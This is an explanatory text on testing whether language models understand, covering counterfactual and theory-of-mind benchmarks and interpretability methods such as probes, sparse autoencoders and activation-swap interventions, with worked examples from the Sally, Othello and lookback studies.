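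In other tasks, knights and bishops swapped starting positions in chess, a guitar had one or two strings retuned, and a programming language otherwise identical to Python numbered list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance under the changed conditions but consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

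A model might also fail because it hadn't taken in the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, much like asking which letter follows *v* in a shuffled alphabet. A model that says 30 comes after 28 has at least registered the rule.

Even so, a lower score doesn't show that a model lacks a general method. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first. The kind of mistake is more informative than the number. A model that answers 62 has probably added in base 10, while one that answers 64 may have used the right method but made a small error.

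Base 9 is also becoming less unusual. Wu and colleagues never claimed that it was absent from the training data, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a set of sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 with answers. A newer model may have been trained on such sums, but testers can change many other rules instead.

More recent studies find the same kind of weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. When the questions came with rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for the smaller. The paper concludes that the models consistently recited what they had memorised, but "consistently" seems too strong for models that still got more than a third of the answers right. *The Illusion of What If* (2026)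 gave six much stronger models open-ended questions about how things would turn out if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Unlike arithmetic problems, open-ended questions don't have a single right answer, so the scores depend more on the judgement of whoever designed the marking.

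A task can also be unfamiliar even if its rules are familiar. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, on retrograde chess, in which the solver works backwards from a position to how it could have come about. The model had two attempts at each of 12 problems and failed to give the required final answer in 22 of the 24 attempts, or in 18 when it could run code. Some failed answers rejected legal histories, or treated a piece that was temporarily in the way as though it could never move.

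Pricope suggests that the web contains few worked explanations of such problems. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and 12 problems are too few to establish much. Retrograde problems are also hard for strong chess players. The result still shows that knowing the rules and performing well on advanced mathematics don't guarantee success at another kind of rule-based reasoning.

### Acting on another's belief

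Sally's story normally ends with a question about what she thinks or where she will look. A model that understands beliefs should also be able to use them when nobody mentions them. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, selected from 3,600 that language models generated. In one, the crisps in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model being tested has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

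The stronger models got over 95 per cent of the awareness questions right. Most of them, including GPT-5, did at least 30 per cent worse at predicting behaviour. The exception was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored 84.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0 per cent on awareness, 40.6 per cent on behaviour and 22.3 per cent on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

Guessing would have given 50 per cent on each question, so the lowest scores are not just the result of confusion. GPT-3.5 predicted behaviour correctly only 7.6 per cent of the time, so it nearly always chose what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. Three people had checked each story that Gu and colleagues kept, and all three had judged it valid. This weakens one possible explanation for the low scores, which is that readers expect a detail in a story to matter and mould that nobody discovers seems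 pointless.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tests whether reminders and extra training can close the gap between answering questions about a character's awareness and predicting the character's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered 99.4 per cent of the awareness questions correctly but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. (Gu and colleagues had measured about 88 per cent on awareness for the same model, so the set-up matters.) A reminder about the character's state of mind raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. Combining the reminder with a little extra training on answered questions raised it to 69.7 per cent.

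The model could evidently do better than its first score indicated, though the reminder did part of the task for it. Help with one kind of question could also worsen its answers to another. When the researchers instead put questions with their answers in the prompt, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0 per cent, but its score on judging behaviour fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

*Agentic Large Language Models* gives three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the belief without the representation affecting its behaviour. The success of reminders supports the idea that models use the ability only when the situation looks like a test of theory of mind.

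A model that predicts what Mary will do is still answering a question. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions in simulated situations and found no consistent sign that it was reasoning from beliefs, but the study tested only one small model. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally story by having the model make Sally believe something instead of saying what she believes. The model can move people between rooms, move objects and change the objects' state, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the kitchen, it might let him see the clock there, send him out and then move the clock.

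Slater and colleagues also built a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model answers questions about a story that achieves the same goal. The table gives the share of 440 false-belief tasks that each model passed, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
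| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but failed two-thirds of the tasks that required action. Among the top four models, the ranking on questions was almost the reverse of the ranking on actions. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions and was the only model to do better than the human participants, but its failures on the two versions were barely related. It succeeded in acting on 73 per cent of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, compared with 82 per cent of those it got right. Its success also varied more than people's did between settings such as a hotel and a military base, although the underlying tasks were the same. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more than people on associations between words.

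GPT-5 planned well when it had to give other people particular beliefs, but did much worse at predicting what an ignorant shopper would do. The difference may be that Slater's tasks state the desired beliefs outright, whereas the story about Mary never mentions belief. This fits the idea that models use the ability mainly when something in the prompt calls for it. But the studies differ in other ways too. The characters in Slater's tasks always go where the model sends them, which makes planning easier than it would be with real people.

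### Lessons from animal testing

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long had to test subjects that may pass or fail for unexpected reasons. Their standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see him. Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed as the taps approached the right number and moved their heads slightly when Hans reached it.

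A language model can't see its questioner, but the text may contain similar cues. To check for them, an assessor can remove the story and leave only the question and the possible answers. If the model still does better than chance, the wording is giving the answer away. Conversations are riskier, because an examiner who knows the answer may keep probing after a wrong reply and move on after a right one. Turing's oral examination has this weakness. To avoid it, the examiner could follow a script or hand over to someone who doesn't know the answers.

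Animal researchers have also learned that the same procedure may not be equally fair to every species. In experiments in the 1990s, chimpanzees were often as likely to beg for food from a person who couldn't see them as from one who could. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food instead, and the subordinate animal tended to go for the piece that its dominant rival couldn't see. Competing over food is more natural for a chimpanzee than begging from a stranger with a covered face, so the earlier failures may have had more to do with the task than with what chimpanzees understand about seeing.

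Slater and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they gave people a display with objects to drag and gave models written commands. They also excluded people who failed either of two easy practice tasks, but didn't screen the models. Excluding those people probably raised the human average, which makes GPT-5's lead more impressive. But the forty participants were online workers with no stake in the outcome, and people with more experience or a stronger reason to succeed might have done better.

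## Reading a model's internal states

All the tests so far assess a system by its behavior. An assessor with white-box access can also look directly for the kind of internal model that Bieger and Thórisson equate with understanding.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that researchers assessing understanding should consider how a system produces its answers as well as the answers themselves, and that they can learn how only from its weights and activations. Like Ullman, he thinks a right answer is stronger evidence from a child than from a model. He objects to the method of studies such as one by engineers at Microsoft, who found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 by looking only at what it wrote.

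### Who can inspect what

Some parts of an AI system are easy to read, such as the harness, which is ordinary source code. Memory can be harder to find because it can be in several places. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the weights (after further training), a long prompt, and a separately managed store. If the store is a text file that contains the note "Sally still thinks it's in the basket", the model may have answered correctly by copying the note. A model's written reasoning is the easiest part to read, but it is still output, and the model can reach its answer by a different process from the one it writes down.

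The remaining parts are numbers, including weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes as another changes. If the gradient of the probability of "basket" with respect to some activation is 0.2, raising that activation by 0.01 will raise the probability by about 0.002.

| | Open model (anyone can download the weights) | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the harness | Readable if the developer publishes it or the assessor writes her own | Usually readable only by the company |
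| Memory files | Readable by whoever runs the harness | Often only partly visible to users |
| Written reasoning | Readable in full | Sometimes only a summary |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Readable and changeable | Available only to the company |

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied the internals of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but could only test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 by sending them questions. Because of such limits on access, most published evidence about internals either concerns models much smaller than the leading ones or comes from the companies that own the models.

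### Variables with names and numbers without them

Source code is readable largely because a programmer chose names for the things in it. A program written to pass the Sally test might contain these two lines:

    marble_location = "box"
    sally_belief = "basket"

A reader can see at once that the program stores Sally's belief separately from the facts. (She should still check that the program uses the second variable, since anyone can name a variable and then ignore it.)

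A trained network may contain the same information, but it isn't labeled. Activation 1,207 in layer 14 might be 0.83 after the Sally story, with no record of what that value means. A single activation also doesn't usually correspond to one thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that networks represent a vast number of features by having them share activations, which is called superposition. A feature is then a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations, and the researcher has to find the right weights.

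### How a probe works

The standard tool for reading a model's internal states is a probe. An assessor could use one to test whether a model's activations reflect where Sally thinks the marble is.

1. **Collect activations.** She runs the model on 2,000 stories and records the activations at one place in the network, such as layer 14 at the last token.
2. **Label them.** She writes 1 if Sally thinks the object is in the first container and 0 if Sally thinks it is in the second. The labels come from the stories, whatever the model would have answered.
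3. **Train a classifier.** She uses 1,600 of the stories to train a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The language model's own weights stay frozen.
4. **Test it.** She measures how often the classifier is right on the other 400 stories.

The classifier computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** contains one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the label is 1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with three activations of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.0, weights of 2, −1 and 0, and a constant of −0.6, the sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.6 = 1.5, and *p* is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to reduce the same −log *p* penalty that developers use for language models. The trained **w** is a candidate for the direction that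 encodes Sally's belief.

### Control labels

If this probe got 92 per cent of the test stories right (an invented figure), some of that accuracy could come from the probe itself, because a classifier with thousands of weights can learn a good deal on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore suggests training a second probe on the same activations with arbitrary labels.

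For Sally's stories, the assessor could toss a coin for each kind of object. Every story about a marble might get a 1 and every story about a cat a 0, whatever anybody believes. If the second probe gets 60 per cent of the test stories right, then

selectivity = 92 − 60 = 32 percentage points.

Guessing would get 50 per cent, so the second probe gained ten points by recognising objects and memorising their labels. The 32 points measure how much better a probe does when the labels reflect Sally's belief than when they are arbitrary. If the second probe had scored 90 per cent, the selectivity would be only two points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something else.

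The same objects have to appear in the training and test stories. If the assessor tossed a coin for every story instead, the second probe would score about 50 per cent on new stories however well it had memorised the training ones, and the control would be useless.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that identified each word's part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech.

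| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With an extra layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The second probe is very slightly the most accurate, but it could also learn almost any labels it was trained on. Measuring selectivity can change conclusions about the model too. Linear probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify each word.

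*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to the control labels Hewitt and Liang use for theirs. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation and the task doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.5 per cent on control labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the study, although another experiment had indicated the opposite. The paper suggests that activations can themselves make arbitrary labels easy to learn, in which case the control score isn't due to the probe alone.

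*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is higher when the probe needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, so it reflects how hard the labels are to extract as well as how accurately the probe predicts them.

Newer studies include controls for particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a right answer when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state was. One control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, so a probe that relied on position alone would do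 equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known probing experiments use the board game Othello because, unlike a story, it leaves no room for argument about what a network should represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between two of their own.

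Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network received no information about the rules or the existence of a board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening, and the error rate was 0.02 per cent.

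The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. On an untrained network with random weights, both kinds of probe got a little over a quarter of the squares wrong.

This last result shows how easily a probe can mislead. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53 per cent of the time, but a probe on an untrained network was right about 74 per cent of the time, because even random weights pass on some information about which moves the players made. Without that baseline, a researcher might have taken 74 per cent accuracy on a trained network as evidence that it had learned something about the board.

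The extra layer left another doubt, because the network might have contained only a record of the moves, from which the more powerful probe worked out the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then got up to 99.6 per cent of the squares right, compared with about 75 per cent with the colour labels.

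The linear probe trained on colours did poorly because the network represents discs relative to the current player. Whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whether the turn is odd or even. Combining these two facts requires an XOR, which no weighted sum can compute. The probe with the extra layer could compute it, so part of the computation took place in the probe rather than in the network. A probe can therefore fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

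(The two papers disagree about the untrained baseline. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 35 per cent there, less than half of Li and colleagues' figure, but 99.6 per cent is far above both.)

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't reveal how a network arranges its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a simple transformation that would align one model's activations with another's. In some cases this worked with up to 99 per cent accuracy, even without matched examples to train on. They call this considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. It is good evidence that very different networks arrange information in similar ways. But all seven learned from the same kind of move lists, so their activations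 might align because the models learned the same regularities in the moves. Only a comparison with the actual board positions can show whether those regularities represent the board.

### Probing for a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes on stories much like Sally's. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the jug contains, ran the text through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and recorded the activations at the last token. They labeled each example with whether the statement was true and whether it matched Noor's belief.

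| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the jug | Is it true? | Does Noor think it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers trained separate probes for each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Most probes for whether Noor believed it did no better than guessing, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

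A score above 80 per cent suggests that the model had already combined what Noor saw with what is true. The last column of the table is another XOR-like combination, so a linear probe that could read those two facts but not their combination would get at most three of the four rows right, or 75 per cent. Random weights can also produce combinations of this kind, however, so it would help to run the same probes on an untrained copy.

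Searching many heads can also make a useless probe look accurate by chance. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. If we tested 1,024 useless probes on 100 stories each, the scores would have a standard deviation of five points, and the best would probably reach about 66 per cent. That is well short of 80, but it would look like a discovery to someone who saw only the best head. Researchers can avoid this error by picking the head using one set of stories and reporting its accuracy on another.

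*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar results in models that process images or video as well as text, where probes on many attention heads could identify what a character believed. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) compared models with different sizes and training in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. They used control tasks to check that the probes weren't succeeding just because larger models have more activations. Larger models and those with further training represented beliefs substantially better, but prompt changes that didn't alter the prompt's meaning could make the representations worse.

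Such sensitivity could mean that the model stops representing the belief when the wording changes, or that it still represents the belief in a direction the old probe doesn't detect. An assessor can distinguish the two by training a new probe on the new wording. If the new probe succeeds, the old probe is more likely to be at fault than the model.

The choice of stories also matters, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), another survey, makes a similar point about probing in general. Steele and colleagues give a good example, though it comes from a model's answers rather than a probe. In their stories, two characters paint a cup different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. A three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 named the colour the observer had seen 87 per cent of the time. But its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the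 observer saw the first or second painter, so it was partly relying on order. If the observer had always seen the second painter, a probe for the observer's belief could have scored perfectly by detecting the most recent colour.

### Finding features without labels

A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for features without labels. It converts a model's activations **x** into a much longer list **f**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

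**f** = ReLU(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁), **x̂** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. In the basic version, training adjusts the *W*s and **b**s to reduce

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, and the second is large when many entries of **f** are active. The researcher sets λ to balance them. Only a few entries can be active at once, so each tends to specialise. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The researcher then reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and names the entry.

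Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found this way in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures. This shows sensitivity, but a feature for bridges in general would respond to all of these too. The researchers therefore also tested for specificity, and found that similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated the feature less strongly than the Golden Gate Bridge did. The same study found millions of other features, including one for transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries and wormholes.

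The names researchers give to features are the weakest part of the method. A researcher who sees that a feature responds to the stories about Sally, Noor and John might call it "false belief", when it responds to people leaving rooms. Testing it on stories in which someone leaves but nothing moves would expose the mistake, but nobody can do this by hand for millions of features.

The autoencoder also reconstructs **x** imperfectly, and the part it misses may be the part the assessor needs. The model may therefore represent Sally's belief even if no feature for it turns up. The length of **f** affects the result too, since a longer list may split one bridge feature into several. Two training runs on the same activations can also produce partly different lists, so it is risky to treat any one list as the model's own set of concepts. Features that look meaningful can appear even in an untrained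 network, because text has a lot of structure that random weights preserve. Li and colleagues, for example, could partly recover the board from an untrained network.

Beckmann and Queloz raise a deeper objection on a sceptic's behalf. Any system that compresses its data efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, so finding one that goes up when a text mentions the bridge doesn't yet show that it represents the bridge.

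### Information that may go unused

Even when a probe is accurate, the information it reads may not affect the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B what characters believed, it chose the right answer in 95 per cent of the true-belief stories but only 33 per cent of the false-belief ones. Yet probes on some of its attention heads were right about the characters' beliefs more than 80 per cent of the time. Either the model computes the characters' beliefs but mostly fails to use them, or the probes detect something that is only correlated with those beliefs.

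The Othello network poses a similar puzzle. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions were all legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. In those cases the network can't have worked out the moves from the complete board that the probe found at a later layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

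The timing of the reading also matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used probes to locate an agent on a grid with 39 squares it could occupy. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe identified the exact square in 34.8 per cent of held-out cases (chance is 2.56 per cent) and was at most one step away in 95.5 per cent. After the reasoning, these figures fell to 13.1 and 60.8 per cent. The model may have discarded its position once it had chosen an action, or it may have stored the position in a form that the probe couldn't read. A more accurate probe wouldn't settle which, or whether the position influenced the choice. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see what the model does.

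## Testing whether the model uses what it represents

A representation of Sally's belief that has no effect on the model's answers is weak evidence of understanding, whichever account the assessor has chosen. On an ability-based account, it doesn't help us predict what the model will do with the next story. On a model-based account, the model resembles someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Beckmann and Queloz take a similar condition from recent philosophical work, that a feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing in a way that explains why the model succeeds.

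To test whether a model uses what it represents, researchers deliberately change its internal state, which is called an intervention. They must first use their hypothesis to predict how the output will change, and then check whether it changes that way.

### Swapping one fact between two stories

Suppose a probe suggests that the layer 14 activations at the last token encode where Sally thinks the marble is. An assessor could test whether the model uses this information by swapping those activations between two stories.

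1. **Run the original story.** Sally is outside when Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box. The model answers "basket".
2. **Run a second story that differs in one fact.** This time Sally watches through a window, and the model answers "box". The assessor saves the activations in question.
3. **Copy them across.** She runs the original story again, but replaces the activations at that one place with the saved ones. The later layers carry on from there as usual.
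4. **Compare the answer with the prediction.** If these activations hold Sally's belief and the model uses them, the answer should change from "basket" to "box".

A change to "box" is not conclusive, because the copied activations might contain only the word "box", ready for output. Swapping activations at the last token in the last layer always transfers the answer, however the model reached it. The assessor can avoid this problem by using different containers in the second story. If Sally watches Anne move the marble from a drawer to a cupboard, the possible explanations predict different answers.

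| What the copied activations contain | Answer to the original story after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | basket |
| The word the model is about to output | cupboard |
| "Sally thinks it's in the second container" | box |

The model gave "box" in neither of the two runs, so this answer is much harder to explain away. (It is also where the marble really is, so a model that the swap had merely confused might say "box" too. A swap in the opposite direction, which should turn "box" into "basket", would rule that out.)

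The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of story pairs for which the altered model gives the predicted answer. For *N* pairs, each with an original story *o* and a second story *c*,

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*M*(*o*, **h** ← **h**(*c*)) = *A*(*o*, *v* ← *v*(*c*))].

Here *M* is the model and *A* is the procedure it supposedly follows. The left side is the model's answer after the activations **h** from the second story replace its own. The right side is the procedure's answer after the same change to its variable *v*, such as Sally's belief. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If they match in 72 of 80 swaps, the accuracy is 90 per cent.

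Whether 90 per cent is impressive depends on the baseline. If the hypothesis predicts no change for half the pairs, a swap that has no effect will score 50 per cent. A good baseline repeats the procedure where it should fail, for instance at an unrelated token or in a network with random weights. Researchers also tend to keep only stories about which the model already answers correctly, so the figure describes how the model gets its right answers but doesn't measure how often it is right.

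### Removing or adding a direction

Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. If **v** is a direction of length 1 that supposedly encodes Sally's belief, the researcher changes the activations **h** to

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**,

which leaves nothing along **v**. If the answers stay the same, the model doesn't need that direction, although it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the answers get worse, the change may simply have damaged the model. It helps to remove a random direction as well, and to check that the model can still say where the marble really is.

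Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the direction **v** to the activations **h**, so that **h**′ = **h** + α**v**. Beckmann and Queloz recount the best-known example, from 2024, in which researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude had previously answered that it was an AI and had none. It now answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a model altered in this way.

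Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature influences Claude's output rather than merely correlating with it. The experiment shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence that Claude relies on the feature to answer ordinary questions about San Francisco, when the activation is at most a tenth as strong as in the experiment. Removing the feature and then asking such questions would be a more direct test.

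### How some models keep track of who knows what

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B that could decode characters' beliefs from the model's activations, even though its answers mostly failed to reflect them. They also intervened on those representations, which changed the model's performance substantially, according to *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025). So the representations affect the answers, but we still don't know how a model works out a character's belief from a story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the general point that features describe activations in isolation, while explaining behaviour requires an account of how the parts affect one another.

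Prakash and colleagues tried to give such an account for very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes the bottle or the cup contains. Some versions also state whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. The prompt includes the rules that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, and that the right answer is "unknown" if they have no belief.

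Of 15 models tested, only three answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly both with and without the sentences about who could see whom. These were Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The researchers studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama in most detail. It scored 95 per cent without those sentences and 92 per cent with them.

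They found that the model repeatedly used a procedure they call a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to your coat and gives you the other half, and later uses your half to find the coat. In the model, the two halves are copies of the same piece of information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information that the model will need. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention compares the two by computing

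weight ∝ exp(**q** · **k** / √*d*),

where **q** comes from the later token, **k** from the earlier one, and *d* is the length of these vectors. When pointer and address match, the weight is large and the model copies the needed information forward. This arrangement suits a system that reads a story before it reaches the question, because it can label everything in advance and fetch only what the question requires.

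The labels record order. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers in two steps.

- **Binding lookback.** At the word "coffee", the model has stored "second character, second object" as an address, together with the label "second drink". The question produces a matching pointer at the last token, and attention brings back "second drink".
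- **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches an address at the word "coffee", and attention brings back the word.

If the story includes a sentence saying that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a third step, the visibility lookback. It gives that sentence its own label and, at later tokens, uses a copy of the label to fetch information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues think this information is Carla's "second character" label, but their experiments don't settle it.

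They tested each step with swaps on 80 pairs of stories, one layer at a time. The table lists the layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama where the predicted change appeared.

| What the researchers copied | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | "unknown" to the right drink |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 | "unknown" to the right drink |
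| Both of these | after 10 | "unknown" to the right drink |
| Names and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | coffee to beer |
| Drinks | 33–38 | coffee to beer |
| Last token | 34–52 | coffee to beer |
| Last token | after 56 | coffee to tea |

The two rows for the last token are the most persuasive. In the second story, Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. After layer 56, copying the last token's activations changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, as we would expect if they encode the word itself. The true rate could still be as low as about 96 per cent. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap consistently produced "beer", which was the answer in neither run. This is what we would expect if the activations there mean "first drink" and the model has yet to look up which drink that is.

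The researchers predicted that some swaps would fail. When they changed the labels on the names and containers without holding the drinks fixed, both halves of the ticket changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same. Similarly, between about layers 24 and 31, copying only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens didn't work, but copying both did. An explanation is easier to disprove if it predicts which interventions will have no effect as well as which will succeed.

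These experiments make it hard to argue that the models answer such questions from word associations alone. It is less clear how much they show about beliefs. Without the visibility sentences, the task only requires remembering who filled what, and the same binding step could answer a question that doesn't mention beliefs. No one in these stories holds a false belief either, since Carla either knows what is in Bob's bottle or has no idea. The visibility lookback is closer to what a model would need for the Sally story, but its contents are the least certain of any step.

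The study covers four story templates, filled in from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 drinks or other contents. The two other models showed the same pattern. With three characters instead of two, all three models could still do the task without visibility sentences, and swaps in Qwen again supported the two lookbacks. None of the three models did the task consistently when the stories specified who could see whom.

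Prakash and colleagues also tried the BigToM test, which does include false beliefs. Its stories are too varied for the full set of swaps, but the swaps they could run worked in similar layers, with the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. They call this preliminary evidence. The directions that held the pointer were quite different from those in the restaurant stories, so the model seems to follow a similar procedure in both but store the information differently. An assessor who looked for the restaurant directions in a BigToM story might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't tracking anything.

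### Swaps in more recent models

Most published interventions are on open models, but Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked on Anthropic's own Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They wanted directions that correspond to words the model could say, even if it isn't about to say them. For each layer ℓ they computed

*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*,

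which measures how a small change in the activations at token *t* affects the last layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged over a thousand prompts to remove whatever was peculiar to one context. Combining the result with the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and exchanged the two amounts. The answer changed to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

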